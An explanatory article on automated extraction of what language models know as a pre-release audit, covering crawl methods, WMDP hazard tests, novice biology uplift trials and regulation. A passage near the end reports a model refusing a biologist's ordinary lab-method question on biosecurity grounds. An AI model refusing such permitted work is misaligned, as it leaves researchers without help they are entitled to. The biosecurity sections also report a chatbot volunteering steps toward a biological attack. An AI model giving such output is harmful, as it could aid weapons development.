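# Automated knowledge extraction as a pre-deployment audit of AI systems: what it can and cannot establish

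## What is an automated audit of a model's knowledge?

An automated audit of a model's knowledge uses a program, rather than a human examiner, to survey what a language model can state as fact. It covers parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its trained weights alone, without search tools or supplied documents. The program sends the model thousands or millions of questions, breaks the answers into single checkable claims, removes duplicates, checks the remaining claims and stores them as a list or database. Some researchers propose running such a survey before a company releases a model, so that the company or an outside evaluator learns what the model can state before the public uses it.

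### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict a missing or following word in a text. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it, comparing its predictions with the actual words, and adjusting the weights to make those words more probable. They don't enter facts directly, but the text contains many, and predictions for the gap in "Dante was born in ___" improve if the weights somehow link Dante with Florence. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models with such gaps and found that BERT, an early Google model, filled many of them correctly without further training. They also warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together.

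A trained language model produces answers from probabilities, not from a set of records it can look up. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards for the general public, explains this under the heading "ChatGPT is not a database". For example, one of the gaps that Petroni and colleagues used was the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. BERT rated Rome and Florence as about equally likely. It has no entry for Conti that someone could find and read, only a leaning towards several Italian cities, including the right one.

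Nobody can open a model's file of weights and copy out the facts. *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) gives the lack of a readable representation as the reason for building an extraction program. Some methods do look inside a model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained a small classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. But the researcher has to supply the question and the candidate answers, so a method like this does not produce a list of the facts nobody thought to test.

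Asking the model for the list fails too. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano et al., 2025) studied a database of about 100 million statements that a program had extracted from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025. The database included 1,200,692 people. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it did not "know" any, then gave a range from millions to billions. ChatGPT also claimed to know more about Chinese than Canadian entities because China is better documented, but the database held more than three Canadian entities for every Chinese one. The model keeps no count of what it knows, so its reply is only plausible text about what the count might be.

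The database figures also call for caution. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates under another name, and only about 75% of the statements that Ghosh and colleagues sampled were true. They also say that ChatGPT's claim to know more men than women is false, because the database has 1.16 women for every man. But the database gives a gender for only about 22% of the people in it, so the ratio is weak evidence against the claim.

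### Fixed benchmarks and open-ended extraction

The usual way to measure a model's knowledge is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers can check each answer against a reference and easily compare models tested on the same questions. But a benchmark covers only what its designers put in. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting error availability bias, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Here it means judging a model only by the questions its testers happened to think of. Hu and colleagues found, for instance, that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had substantial knowledge about art periods and hobbies. Existing knowledge bases do not cover these subjects, so a test drawn from those knowledge bases would have missed them.

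Knowledge extraction starts from a name or a topic instead of a list of questions. The program collects whatever the model outputs about it, uses the answers to form new questions, and continues until the budget runs out or until saturation, when further questions yield almost no new statements. This can bring up subjects that no tester listed. But no one has written down the correct answers in advance or knows how long a complete list of them would be.

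Benchmarks and extraction can give very different impressions of the same model. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, compared with the 75% that Ghosh and colleagues found for its extracted statements. The figures are compatible because picking an answer from a short list is a different task from producing its own statements about obscure people, but a buyer who saw only the exam score would expect too much of those statements. A benchmark is the better choice if the auditor can list every fact that matters beforehand, and extraction is worthwhile when that isn't possible.

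*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced LAMA in 2019, a fill-in-the-blank test that *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) credits with founding the field. On LAMA's largest set of encyclopedic facts, the bigger version of BERT ranked the right word first 32% of the time. LAMA's designers acknowledged that this was a lower bound, because rewording a prompt sometimes brought out a fact that the first wording had missed. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues replaced the fixed list of questions with a program, LMCRAWL. It started from a single name, such as Alan Turing, prompted GPT-3 for the kinds of fact that applied to it and then for the facts themselves, and repeated this for the names that came up, for no more than two steps. In 2024 Hu and colleagues used the same idea on a larger scale to build GPTKB, a database of 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities, all drawn from GPT-4o-mini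 starting from one name. The GPT-4.1 database, with its 1.2 million persons, is the next version. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a program divide a subject into ever smaller subtopics and question the model on each until saturation. They present this as "a methodology for auditing model knowledge before deployment".

An audit combines a claim about the model, evidence for or against that claim, and a decision that depends on them. Suppose a company claims that its assistant for pharmacists has accurate knowledge of drug interactions. Extracting the assistant's statements about drug interactions and checking them provides evidence about that claim. For this to be an audit, someone must also have decided beforehand what result would stop the release. Yang and colleagues supply a way to collect the evidence, but they don't specify a result at which a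 developer should hold a model back. They questioned models that were already public, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, about three branches of machine learning. They propose pre-deployment auditing as a use for their method but have not yet tried it.

### Four levels of knowledge

Much of the difficulty in interpreting an audit comes from the word "know", which can mean at least four things. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless fact as its running example: the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The table shows what it would take to find this fact under each meaning.

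| Level | What it covers | How to look for the Boardwalk fact |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded knowledge | Information that someone can show to be present in the model's internal computations, whether or not the model ever outputs it | Inspect the internal activity, or supply a text about Oasis that breaks off just before the club's name and see whether the model completes it |
| Extractable knowledge | The correct statements that a given questioning procedure can obtain | Run the procedure and search its output for the club |
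| Stated knowledge | What the model says in reply to an open question about a subject | Ask for an account of the band's early years |
| Answer rate in use | The share of realistic user conversations in which the released system gives the correct information | Count how often users who want the name of the club get it |

Calderon and colleagues treat a model's correct completion of the broken-off text as sufficient evidence that its weights encode the fact. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, passed this test for 95–98%. The researchers then removed the surrounding text and asked about each fact in both directions: where did Oasis play its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? They counted a fact as known only if the model could answer in both directions and in more than one wording. The same models failed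 on 26–34% of the facts. When the models could produce intermediate reasoning before answering, which the field calls thinking, they failed on 11–12%.

The direction of the question also mattered. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 without thinking answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the original text and 74% of reversed ones. An audit that reaches Oasis and collects facts about the band may therefore find the Boardwalk, while one that reaches the Boardwalk and asks who played there may not find Oasis. Whether a fact counts as extractable depends on the procedure, even when the weights are the same. Having the model continue a broken-off text is a powerful procedure, but the auditor must already have a text containing the fact, so it is little help in finding facts that nobody suspected.

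A model can encode a fact that an auditor cannot find by asking questions alone. In about 9% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues put to three models, the classifier reading the model's internal activity ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for larger ones.

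Suppose the audit did collect the Boardwalk fact. A user who asks the same model to describe Oasis gets a few paragraphs, which may well cover the band's members and best-known songs but leave out the club, even though that fact is extractable. Yang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale with Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta. Repeatedly asking "What else?" about a subject produced about a twentieth as many valid statements as asking about its subtopics. They attribute this to a pull towards generic, high-probability text. Whatever the cause, a fact's absence from an open answer is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

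Even a fact that appears reliably in open answers can fail to reach users. The user may ask about it starting from the club, which is the harder direction. The company may have switched thinking off to save money, or told the assistant to discuss only train tickets. The answer rate in use then drops, although the weights have not changed. The rate can also be higher than the weights alone would allow, since a released assistant with web search may find the Boardwalk when the model holds nothing about it. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* adds that answers from a search and from the model itself need not agree. The levels are therefore not nested, and a measurement at one is at best indirect evidence about another.

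### Access, judges and scores

What an auditor can examine depends on access. Black-box auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, like anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet. White-box auditors can also inspect or retrain the weights. Extraction needs only black-box access, so Hu and colleagues could build a database from a closed OpenAI model. The classifier of Gekhman and colleagues needs white-box access, and Calderon and colleagues designed their completion test because the makers of the strongest models do not share the weights. The type of access matters most when a model answers "I don't know". From the outside, that answer could reflect ignorance, a failure of recall, or concealment of something the model knows.

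No team of people can read 100 million statements, so auditors use a judge model for much of the checking. This is a language model that decides whether statements are duplicates, relevant or true. It works best when it has a reference answer. Calderon and colleagues had one for every question, and when they graded the same responses with a Google model and an OpenAI model, the two agreed 98.2% of the time. Open-ended extraction has no reference answers, so the judge has to rely on search results or its own parametric knowledge.

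Auditors usually report two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the collected statements that are correct. If an audit collects 100 statements about Oasis and 90 of them are right, its precision is 90%. Recall is the share of a reference set that the audit collected. If an encyclopedia lists 300 facts about the band and the audit found 60 of them, its recall against that encyclopedia is 20%. Cohen and colleagues reported a precision of 82–92% for LMCRAWL but no recall, because there was no complete list of the facts GPT-3 held. Instead, they reported the number of verified facts, which they describe as recall "without the denominator".

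To get a total to measure against, Yang and colleagues pooled the valid statements from all the models in a comparison, removed duplicates, and calculated each model's share of the pool. Llama-3.1-405B reached 39.0%, and the smallest model in its family reached 27.3%. These are shares of what three Llama models produced under one procedure, not of what each model knows. Adding a fourth model that produced new statements would lower the 405B model's share even if that model stayed the same.

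## Why examine what a model knows before it is released?

A developer has a model's training text and benchmark scores, but these don't reveal all the knowledge that users could get from the model. Auditing the model before release makes sense if some of the unseen knowledge could harm or mislead people and the developer can still do something about it. This matters most when nobody can undo the release. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others, and the evidence on hazardous science, the most alarming part, is mixed.

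### From training data to a release decision

Developers can search their training text for a name or a formula, but this shows only what went into training, and models lose or garble some of it. Yang and colleagues compared a general-purpose version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, with a version that had extra training for writing code. The coding version produced fewer valid statements about machine learning systems, although a buyer would expect it to know more about a subject so close to programming. It produced 40.4% of the two versions' pooled valid statements, compared with 61.4% for the general version. On probabilistic methods, which have less to do with code, the figures were 34.0% and 66.7%.

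Despite these percentages, the coding version may still have the knowledge missing from its list. In each subject the two shares add up to roughly 100%, so the two lists hardly overlapped, even though both versions come from the same base model. Either each run recorded only part of what its model could state, or the program failed to match statements that meant the same thing. The comparison does show that a description of a model's training is a poor guide to what a survey will find.

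Benchmarks do not remove the availability bias that Hu and colleagues identified, and with dangerous subjects this bias can cause harm. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times report on experts who test chatbots for AI companies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot gave him steps towards a biological attack that he had not requested, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He also said that the company added safeguards after his test, though he considered them insufficient. This is one expert's account of a conversation that the public cannot read, and a person rather than a program asked the questions. Still, it is a case in which testing revealed knowledge that no tester had listed, and the company changed its product as a result.

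Personal data, like hazardous science, is knowledge that could affect a release. The database extracted from GPT-4.1 has entries for 1.2 million people, and a developer could search such a database for home addresses or medical conditions. A private person's diagnosis can harm them even if it is false, so a developer who found one could remove the source pages and retrain the model, or block answers about private individuals.

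Auditors need a different test to find memorised copyrighted text. If a developer learns that a model can continue a recent novel word for word for several pages, it might seek a licence, drop the book from the next training run or filter the output. But an ordinary extraction program would probably miss this memorisation, because it does not keep the original wording. The auditor would have to give the model the opening of a passage and compare the continuation with the book.

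An audit can also find false beliefs that a model states confidently. An assistant for pharmacists might say without hedging, across several wordings of the question, that two drugs are safe to take together when they are not. One such finding could justify keeping the assistant out of pharmacies until the developer corrected the error, or connecting the assistant to a reliable drug database. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes would be much less useful, because pharmacists would not know which answers to doubt.

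Examining a model before release gives developers the chance to filter the training text, retrain, restrict what the product will answer, or warn its users, though they may not have time for all of these. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, and estimates that recent filters for questions about weapons took months to develop (METR, 2026). A company that found a problem in the last week could only rely on the filters it already had, issue a warning, or delay the release. It would be more useful to survey an earlier version while retraining is still possible, then repeat the survey on the final one, since the Qwen comparison suggests that later training can change the result.

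The case for an audit before release is strongest for open models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot retrieve them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later. According to the METR post, running at a higher risk for a few months may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but not for releases that nobody can roll back. Removing dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights offers limited protection. As TIME reported in 2024, someone with the weights could teach the model the knowledge again, for example by training it on virology papers. For a hosted model, the case is strongest where the first disclosure already does the damage, as with a person's medical history.

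### WMDP and the meaning of a low score

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a prominent public test meant to measure hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and technical consultants in those fields worked out the stages an attacker would have to go through, then wrote questions on what the attacker might need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

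The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information rather than the information itself, because publishing that would help attackers. One published question is which feature of the Epstein–Barr virus researchers often exploit when they study herpesviruses. This is ordinary virology, but someone who lacks that sort of knowledge is unlikely to make much progress on anything more dangerous.

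For the same reason, the designers considered a low score more informative than a high one. If the hazardous knowledge depends on the precursor knowledge, a model without the precursor knowledge probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too. But a model with a high score might still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. *Introducing WMDP*, an announcement by Scale AI, which helped create the test, gives the same advice on interpreting the scores. TIME reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, although research at the time suggested that it was no more help to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

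A low score on proxy questions suggests that a model lacks dangerous knowledge only if scores on those questions track scores on the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 questions they had removed from the biology set as too sensitive to publish. They put these privately to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the hazardous knowledge. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two small models in one field.

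A model could also score low for reasons other than lacking the knowledge. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told TIME that it is easy to test whether a model readily answers questions, but harder to learn whether the information is no longer in the model.

WMDP can reassure people only when a model fails it, so it is of little use once strong models pass. METR describes this as a general change in biology testing. Until recently, companies could help rule out a risk by showing that a model did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

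Knowledge extraction can't simply replace multiple-choice questions as a way to reassure people that a model doesn't know something, because a fact's absence from a list of extracted statements is weaker evidence of ignorance than a wrong answer. An extraction audit is better at finding knowledge that no one expected the model to have, like the material Relman came across.

### Is knowledge enough to cause harm?

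The strongest objection to auditing knowledge is that knowing how to do something doesn't mean being able to do it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this is true of biology. Published protocols have covered most of the relevant techniques for decades and aren't hard to find, but beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through repetition and supervision. Even moving small amounts of liquid with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts. If Olvera is right, a list of what a model can state about virology mostly measures access to information that was already easy to find.

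Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical effect directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with objectives but no instructions. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

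In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI access cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the interval includes both no effect and a small negative effect. A large benefit looks unlikely, but a modest one is quite plausible. Participants with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and did so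 about six days earlier. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems fair. Even so, the METR author, who helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

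*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and conversations to see whether the novices failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models gave them bad advice. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which depends on analysis rather than manual skill. Of the 60 participants with AI who got that far, the original study counted 56 as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 56 could have succeeded, the rate would have been only 21%.

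This weakens the objection, since part of the barrier was wrong advice, and developers can train models to give better advice. But a list of extracted facts would not necessarily have revealed the problem. To choose the right DNA, the models had to analyse sequences that the participants gave them, and a survey of what a model can state about biology does not test that ability.

Models have also improved since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the damaging mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult laboratory troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices using AI scored only 28%, so they failed to benefit from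 much of what the models could do on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on longer problems solved at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

These are good reasons not to apply the trial's result to current models, but they don't show that current models would help a beginner succeed in a laboratory. Showing that would take another trial. The companies have not waited for one. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

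Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if existing knowledge becomes easier to access. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, says that few people want to commit terrorism at all. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, responds to the claim that search engines already provide the information. He argues that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from trying, and probably failing, to find the pieces. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, that would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an opinion about a result that no one has obtained, but it implies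 that even a large gain in laboratory skill would lead to a much smaller rise in risk.

The objection defeats a simple rule such as "block any model that knows virology". If an audit finds that a model knows a dangerous subject, that is a reason to run a more expensive test of what people can do with the knowledge. But the objection hardly applies to the other kinds of knowledge. Revealing a stranger's diagnosis or making a false statement about drug safety can do harm without any laboratory skill, and a model that prints a memorized chapter has already copied it. Audits of these subjects bear more directly on the release decision, although hazardous science gets most of the attention.

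### What an audit costs

METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, both sets of biology questions. The trial's cost is therefore in line with that of a good benchmark, and the post argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Time is a bigger difficulty, because preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was under way. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between.

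An extraction program could be one of the quicker tests because it needs no participants and nobody has to write the questions. It saves less time if someone has to verify the answers. Yang and colleagues concede that their judge model does not replace experts when the stakes are high, which is when an audit would matter most. A company could survey thousands of harmless topics with little human work, but it would still need an expert, such as a virologist, to read the answers on worrying ones.

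Restricting a model because of what an audit finds can also block legitimate work. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a molecular biologist's question about a laboratory method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor and the open models in the comparison answered, and the biologist graded two of the open models higher than the predecessor. The comparison used one question and one judge, and the models could search for papers, so the grades do not measure parametric knowledge. But restricting a model because an audit found "biology" in it would probably lead to similar refusals, and users could turn to an open model instead. To be much use here, an audit would have to separate dangerous statements from the ordinary science around them.

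### The audit as a dangerous document

An auditor who extracts everything a model can state about a dangerous subject produces a document that may be more dangerous than the model. Participants in the laboratory trial lost time to plausible but wrong answers, and an attacker who relied on a model would too. A list of answers that the audit has already checked could save the attacker much of that time.

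WMDP faced a milder version of this problem because it published questions rather than verified facts. It excluded every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two more experts then reviewed each question, and outside lawyers checked the set against American export controls. Anjali Gopal, one of the researchers, told TIME that much of the experts' work went into finding questions that would test for dangerous knowledge but still be safe to publish.

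Auditors can't screen out dangerous information before running an extraction program, because no one knows what it will find. They could limit the program to subjects close to the dangerous ones, as WMDP does, but this would make the search less open-ended, which was part of its appeal. They could have the program record only the number of statements it found on each topic and delete the statements themselves. That would protect the information, but experts could not later check whether the statements were true or dangerous. Auditors could also keep the full list under tight security. They should then run the judge model on their own computers, since sending the statements to another company's model would create a second copy.

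Li and colleagues built a public test partly because developers kept their evaluations private, so outside researchers couldn't examine or improve the methods. A sensible compromise between secrecy and openness would be to publish the method and its results on harmless subjects, and let a few vetted people see the dangerous findings. Personal data needs similar protection, because a searchable list of a model's outputs about a million people is a new database about them, whatever its purpose.

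### Does anyone require a knowledge audit?

The main rules for AI developers concern what a model can do, how it behaves and what went into it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and capabilities. A company could include an extraction survey in that testing, but the code doesn't require one. The code also commits signatories to safeguards against output that infringes copyright, without requiring them to list what the model has memorised.

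California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers' own frameworks have used similar terms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets the "High" level for biology at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. A developer may use knowledge tests as evidence of how much a model would help, as the companies did with virology scores, but a model could state thousands of facts about viruses without reaching the threshold.

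Governments are also building institutions for this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, and to use AI to speed up medical research.

European data protection law comes closest to requiring a knowledge audit. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A developer who wants to claim anonymity therefore has a reason to try extraction first. The opinion does not prescribe a particular program and covers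 only personal data, so a developer could meet its condition without checking the model's knowledge of drug interactions, for example.

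## How does an automated audit decide what to ask?

Automated audit programs differ mainly in where they get their next question. A recursive crawl gets it from the model's previous answers. A taxonomy program has the model divide a subject into smaller topics, then asks about each one. An error search draws its questions from an outside text such as Wikipedia and concentrates on passages similar to those the model has already got wrong.

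### Crawling from name to name

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB, the database of GPT-4o-mini's statements, with a recursive crawl that started from one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The program prompted the model to list all the facts it could about Bush as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). It then prompted the same model to identify which objects were named entities, meaning particular people, places, organisations or works. MIT and Bush's birthplace, Everett in Massachusetts, are named entities, but a date or a web address isn't. The program queued each new name and prompted the model about it in the next round. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

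The researchers added the test for names because early versions of the crawl expanded into translations and other facts about words. The test keeps the queue manageable, but it also narrows the audit. The prompt instructs the model to return an empty list for any subject that isn't a named entity, so a query about Louis Pasteur can return facts, but a query about fermentation should return nothing. Facts about fermentation can enter the database only through answers about a person, a company or a place.

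The wording of the prompt also affects how much the model returns. When Hu and colleagues gave no hint of how many facts they expected, the model returned similar numbers for famous and obscure subjects. Their final prompt therefore mentions 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the finished database, 860,000 entities have 10 statements, another 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest have close to 10 or 50. Both numbers appear in the prompt, so the number of statements per entity probably reflects the prompt as much as the model's knowledge.

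Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl after ten rounds, before it finished on its own. By then the program had asked about 5.8 million names and received an answer for half of them. It worked quickly because OpenAI's service accepted up to a million names at a time, in batches of 10,000.

The program merged duplicates only after the crawl. The model had used 788,000 different names for relations, many of them variants such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and merging similar ones left 567,000. To find duplicate people, the program compared those with the same birth date. It treated two as the same person if their names were similar and 30% of their statements matched exactly. It did not check rivers this way, so the database has separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe" and at least two other versions. The program used a question on each of these entries instead of asking about something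 new.

In 2025 the group repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, using the same seed and ten-round limit. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar number of statements, covering twice as many entities. The table compares these crawls with the latest version, which uses a different procedure.

| Version | Model that supplied the statements | Statements | Entities | Time | Cost |
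|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500, including trial runs |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

The totals don't show which model holds the most knowledge. In the first two versions, they depend on where the researchers stopped, and a longer crawl could have cost far more. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that crawling GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, would cost about $825,000, assuming a larger model would have proportionately more knowledge to extract.

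### Working out what a name refers to

The early crawls kept one entry per name, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* shared an entry, and a question about "Munich" could bring back facts about either. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses this by having the program work out what a name refers to before asking about it.

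Suppose the database already has an entry for the city of Munich, and the model then lists *Munich* as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and prompts a model with them and the statement about Amalric to check whether the new name matches any of them. If the model finds no match, the program prompts it for a short description, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film". The program then compares this description with any other entries that have exactly the same name, and creates a new entry if there is still no match. Later prompts for facts about *Munich* include the description so that the answers are about the film.

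This reduced 2,316,275 different names to 1,592,185 entities, so the program had almost a third fewer subjects to ask about. It also separated things that share a name, including 309 university departments called "Faculty of Law". When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, the database listed 365 members of the Eurozone, and with the new method it listed 30. The true number is 21, and they attribute most of the remaining excess to confusion between countries and their governments.

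Merging during the crawl is better than merging afterwards because it changes the later questions. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which presents the database's public website, gives the example of "The Big Apple". Once the program has matched this name to New York City, it collects later facts under one entry and doesn't crawl the nickname separately. The website also shows the route from Vannevar Bush to any fact and the alternatives the program considered. An auditor needs this sort of record to find out why a program asked some questions and not others.

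A wrong merge can do more damage than a duplicate, because the program may never ask about one of the two things it merged, and a reader of the database would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. In a sample of 100 cases where the program had matched a name to an entry under a different name, nine of the matches were wrong.

The new procedure is also slow. The program has to hold some names back, because if it handled two new names for the same thing at once, neither would be in the database yet for the other to match. The crawl took 70 days, too long for the short gap before release that METR describes. A developer could therefore use this method only on an earlier version of the model or on one subject.

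The drop from 100 million statements to 38.4 million does not measure how many duplicates the earlier databases contained, because the models changed along with the method. GPT-5.1 supplied the new statements, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini made the matching decisions.

### Crawls of a single topic

A smaller crawl can continue until there are no names left to ask about. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) restricted the crawl to one topic, such as ancient Babylon. A crawl of GPT-4.1-mini that started from King Hammurabi produced about 1,670 entities and 11,700 statements in three hours. All ten runs ended on their own, and the whole study cost about $80 in OpenAI fees.

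The choice of seed made little difference. When Giordano and Razniewski started from ten different seeds, including minor deities and famous kings, the crawls averaged about 1,680 entities. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that starting with Vannevar Bush was harmless, at least for subjects with many links between them.

The language and the model mattered much more. Crawls in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours, when the researchers stopped them. The program kept finding longer names for things it already had. In Italian, for example, it went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1, did not finish in English either. Llama's 440,000 entities included the Central Bank of Iraq, which opened in 1947. An auditor therefore can't rely on a crawl to end by itself and needs a limit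 on time or money as well.

### Dividing a subject into topics

A crawl suits subjects made up of people, places and works. Yang and colleagues wanted to survey subjects such as deep learning, where much of the knowledge is principles and methods. They tried four ways of questioning, which they call policies, on Llama-3.1-405B.

The simplest policy is to keep asking "What else?". In self-criticism, the program shows the model the list so far and asks only for missing theories, special cases or basic principles. In a recursive taxonomy, the model divides the subject into a set number of categories and each category into the same number of topics, and the program then questions it on each topic separately. With expert personas, the model proposes different kinds of expert on the subject, such as an engineer and a legal scholar. The program then has the model answer as each expert, showing it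 the shared list and asking for additions.

The table shows how many valid statements each policy produced relative to the smallest taxonomy, averaged over three branches of machine learning. A yield of 2 means twice as many.

| Policy | Yield |
|---|---|
| "What else?" | 0.28 |
| Self-criticism | 0.32 |
| Taxonomy with 4 topics | 1.00 |
| Taxonomy with 9 topics | 2.15 |
| Taxonomy with 25 topics | 5.98 |
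| 3 expert personas | 1.42 |
| 10 expert personas | 2.87 |
| 20 expert personas | 4.19 |

Yang and colleagues write that the first two policies level off below 0.3, although self-criticism is slightly above that in their detailed results. Either way, asking the model to find the gaps in its own list hardly helped. They conclude that even a very capable model needs an explicit structure to produce its less common knowledge.

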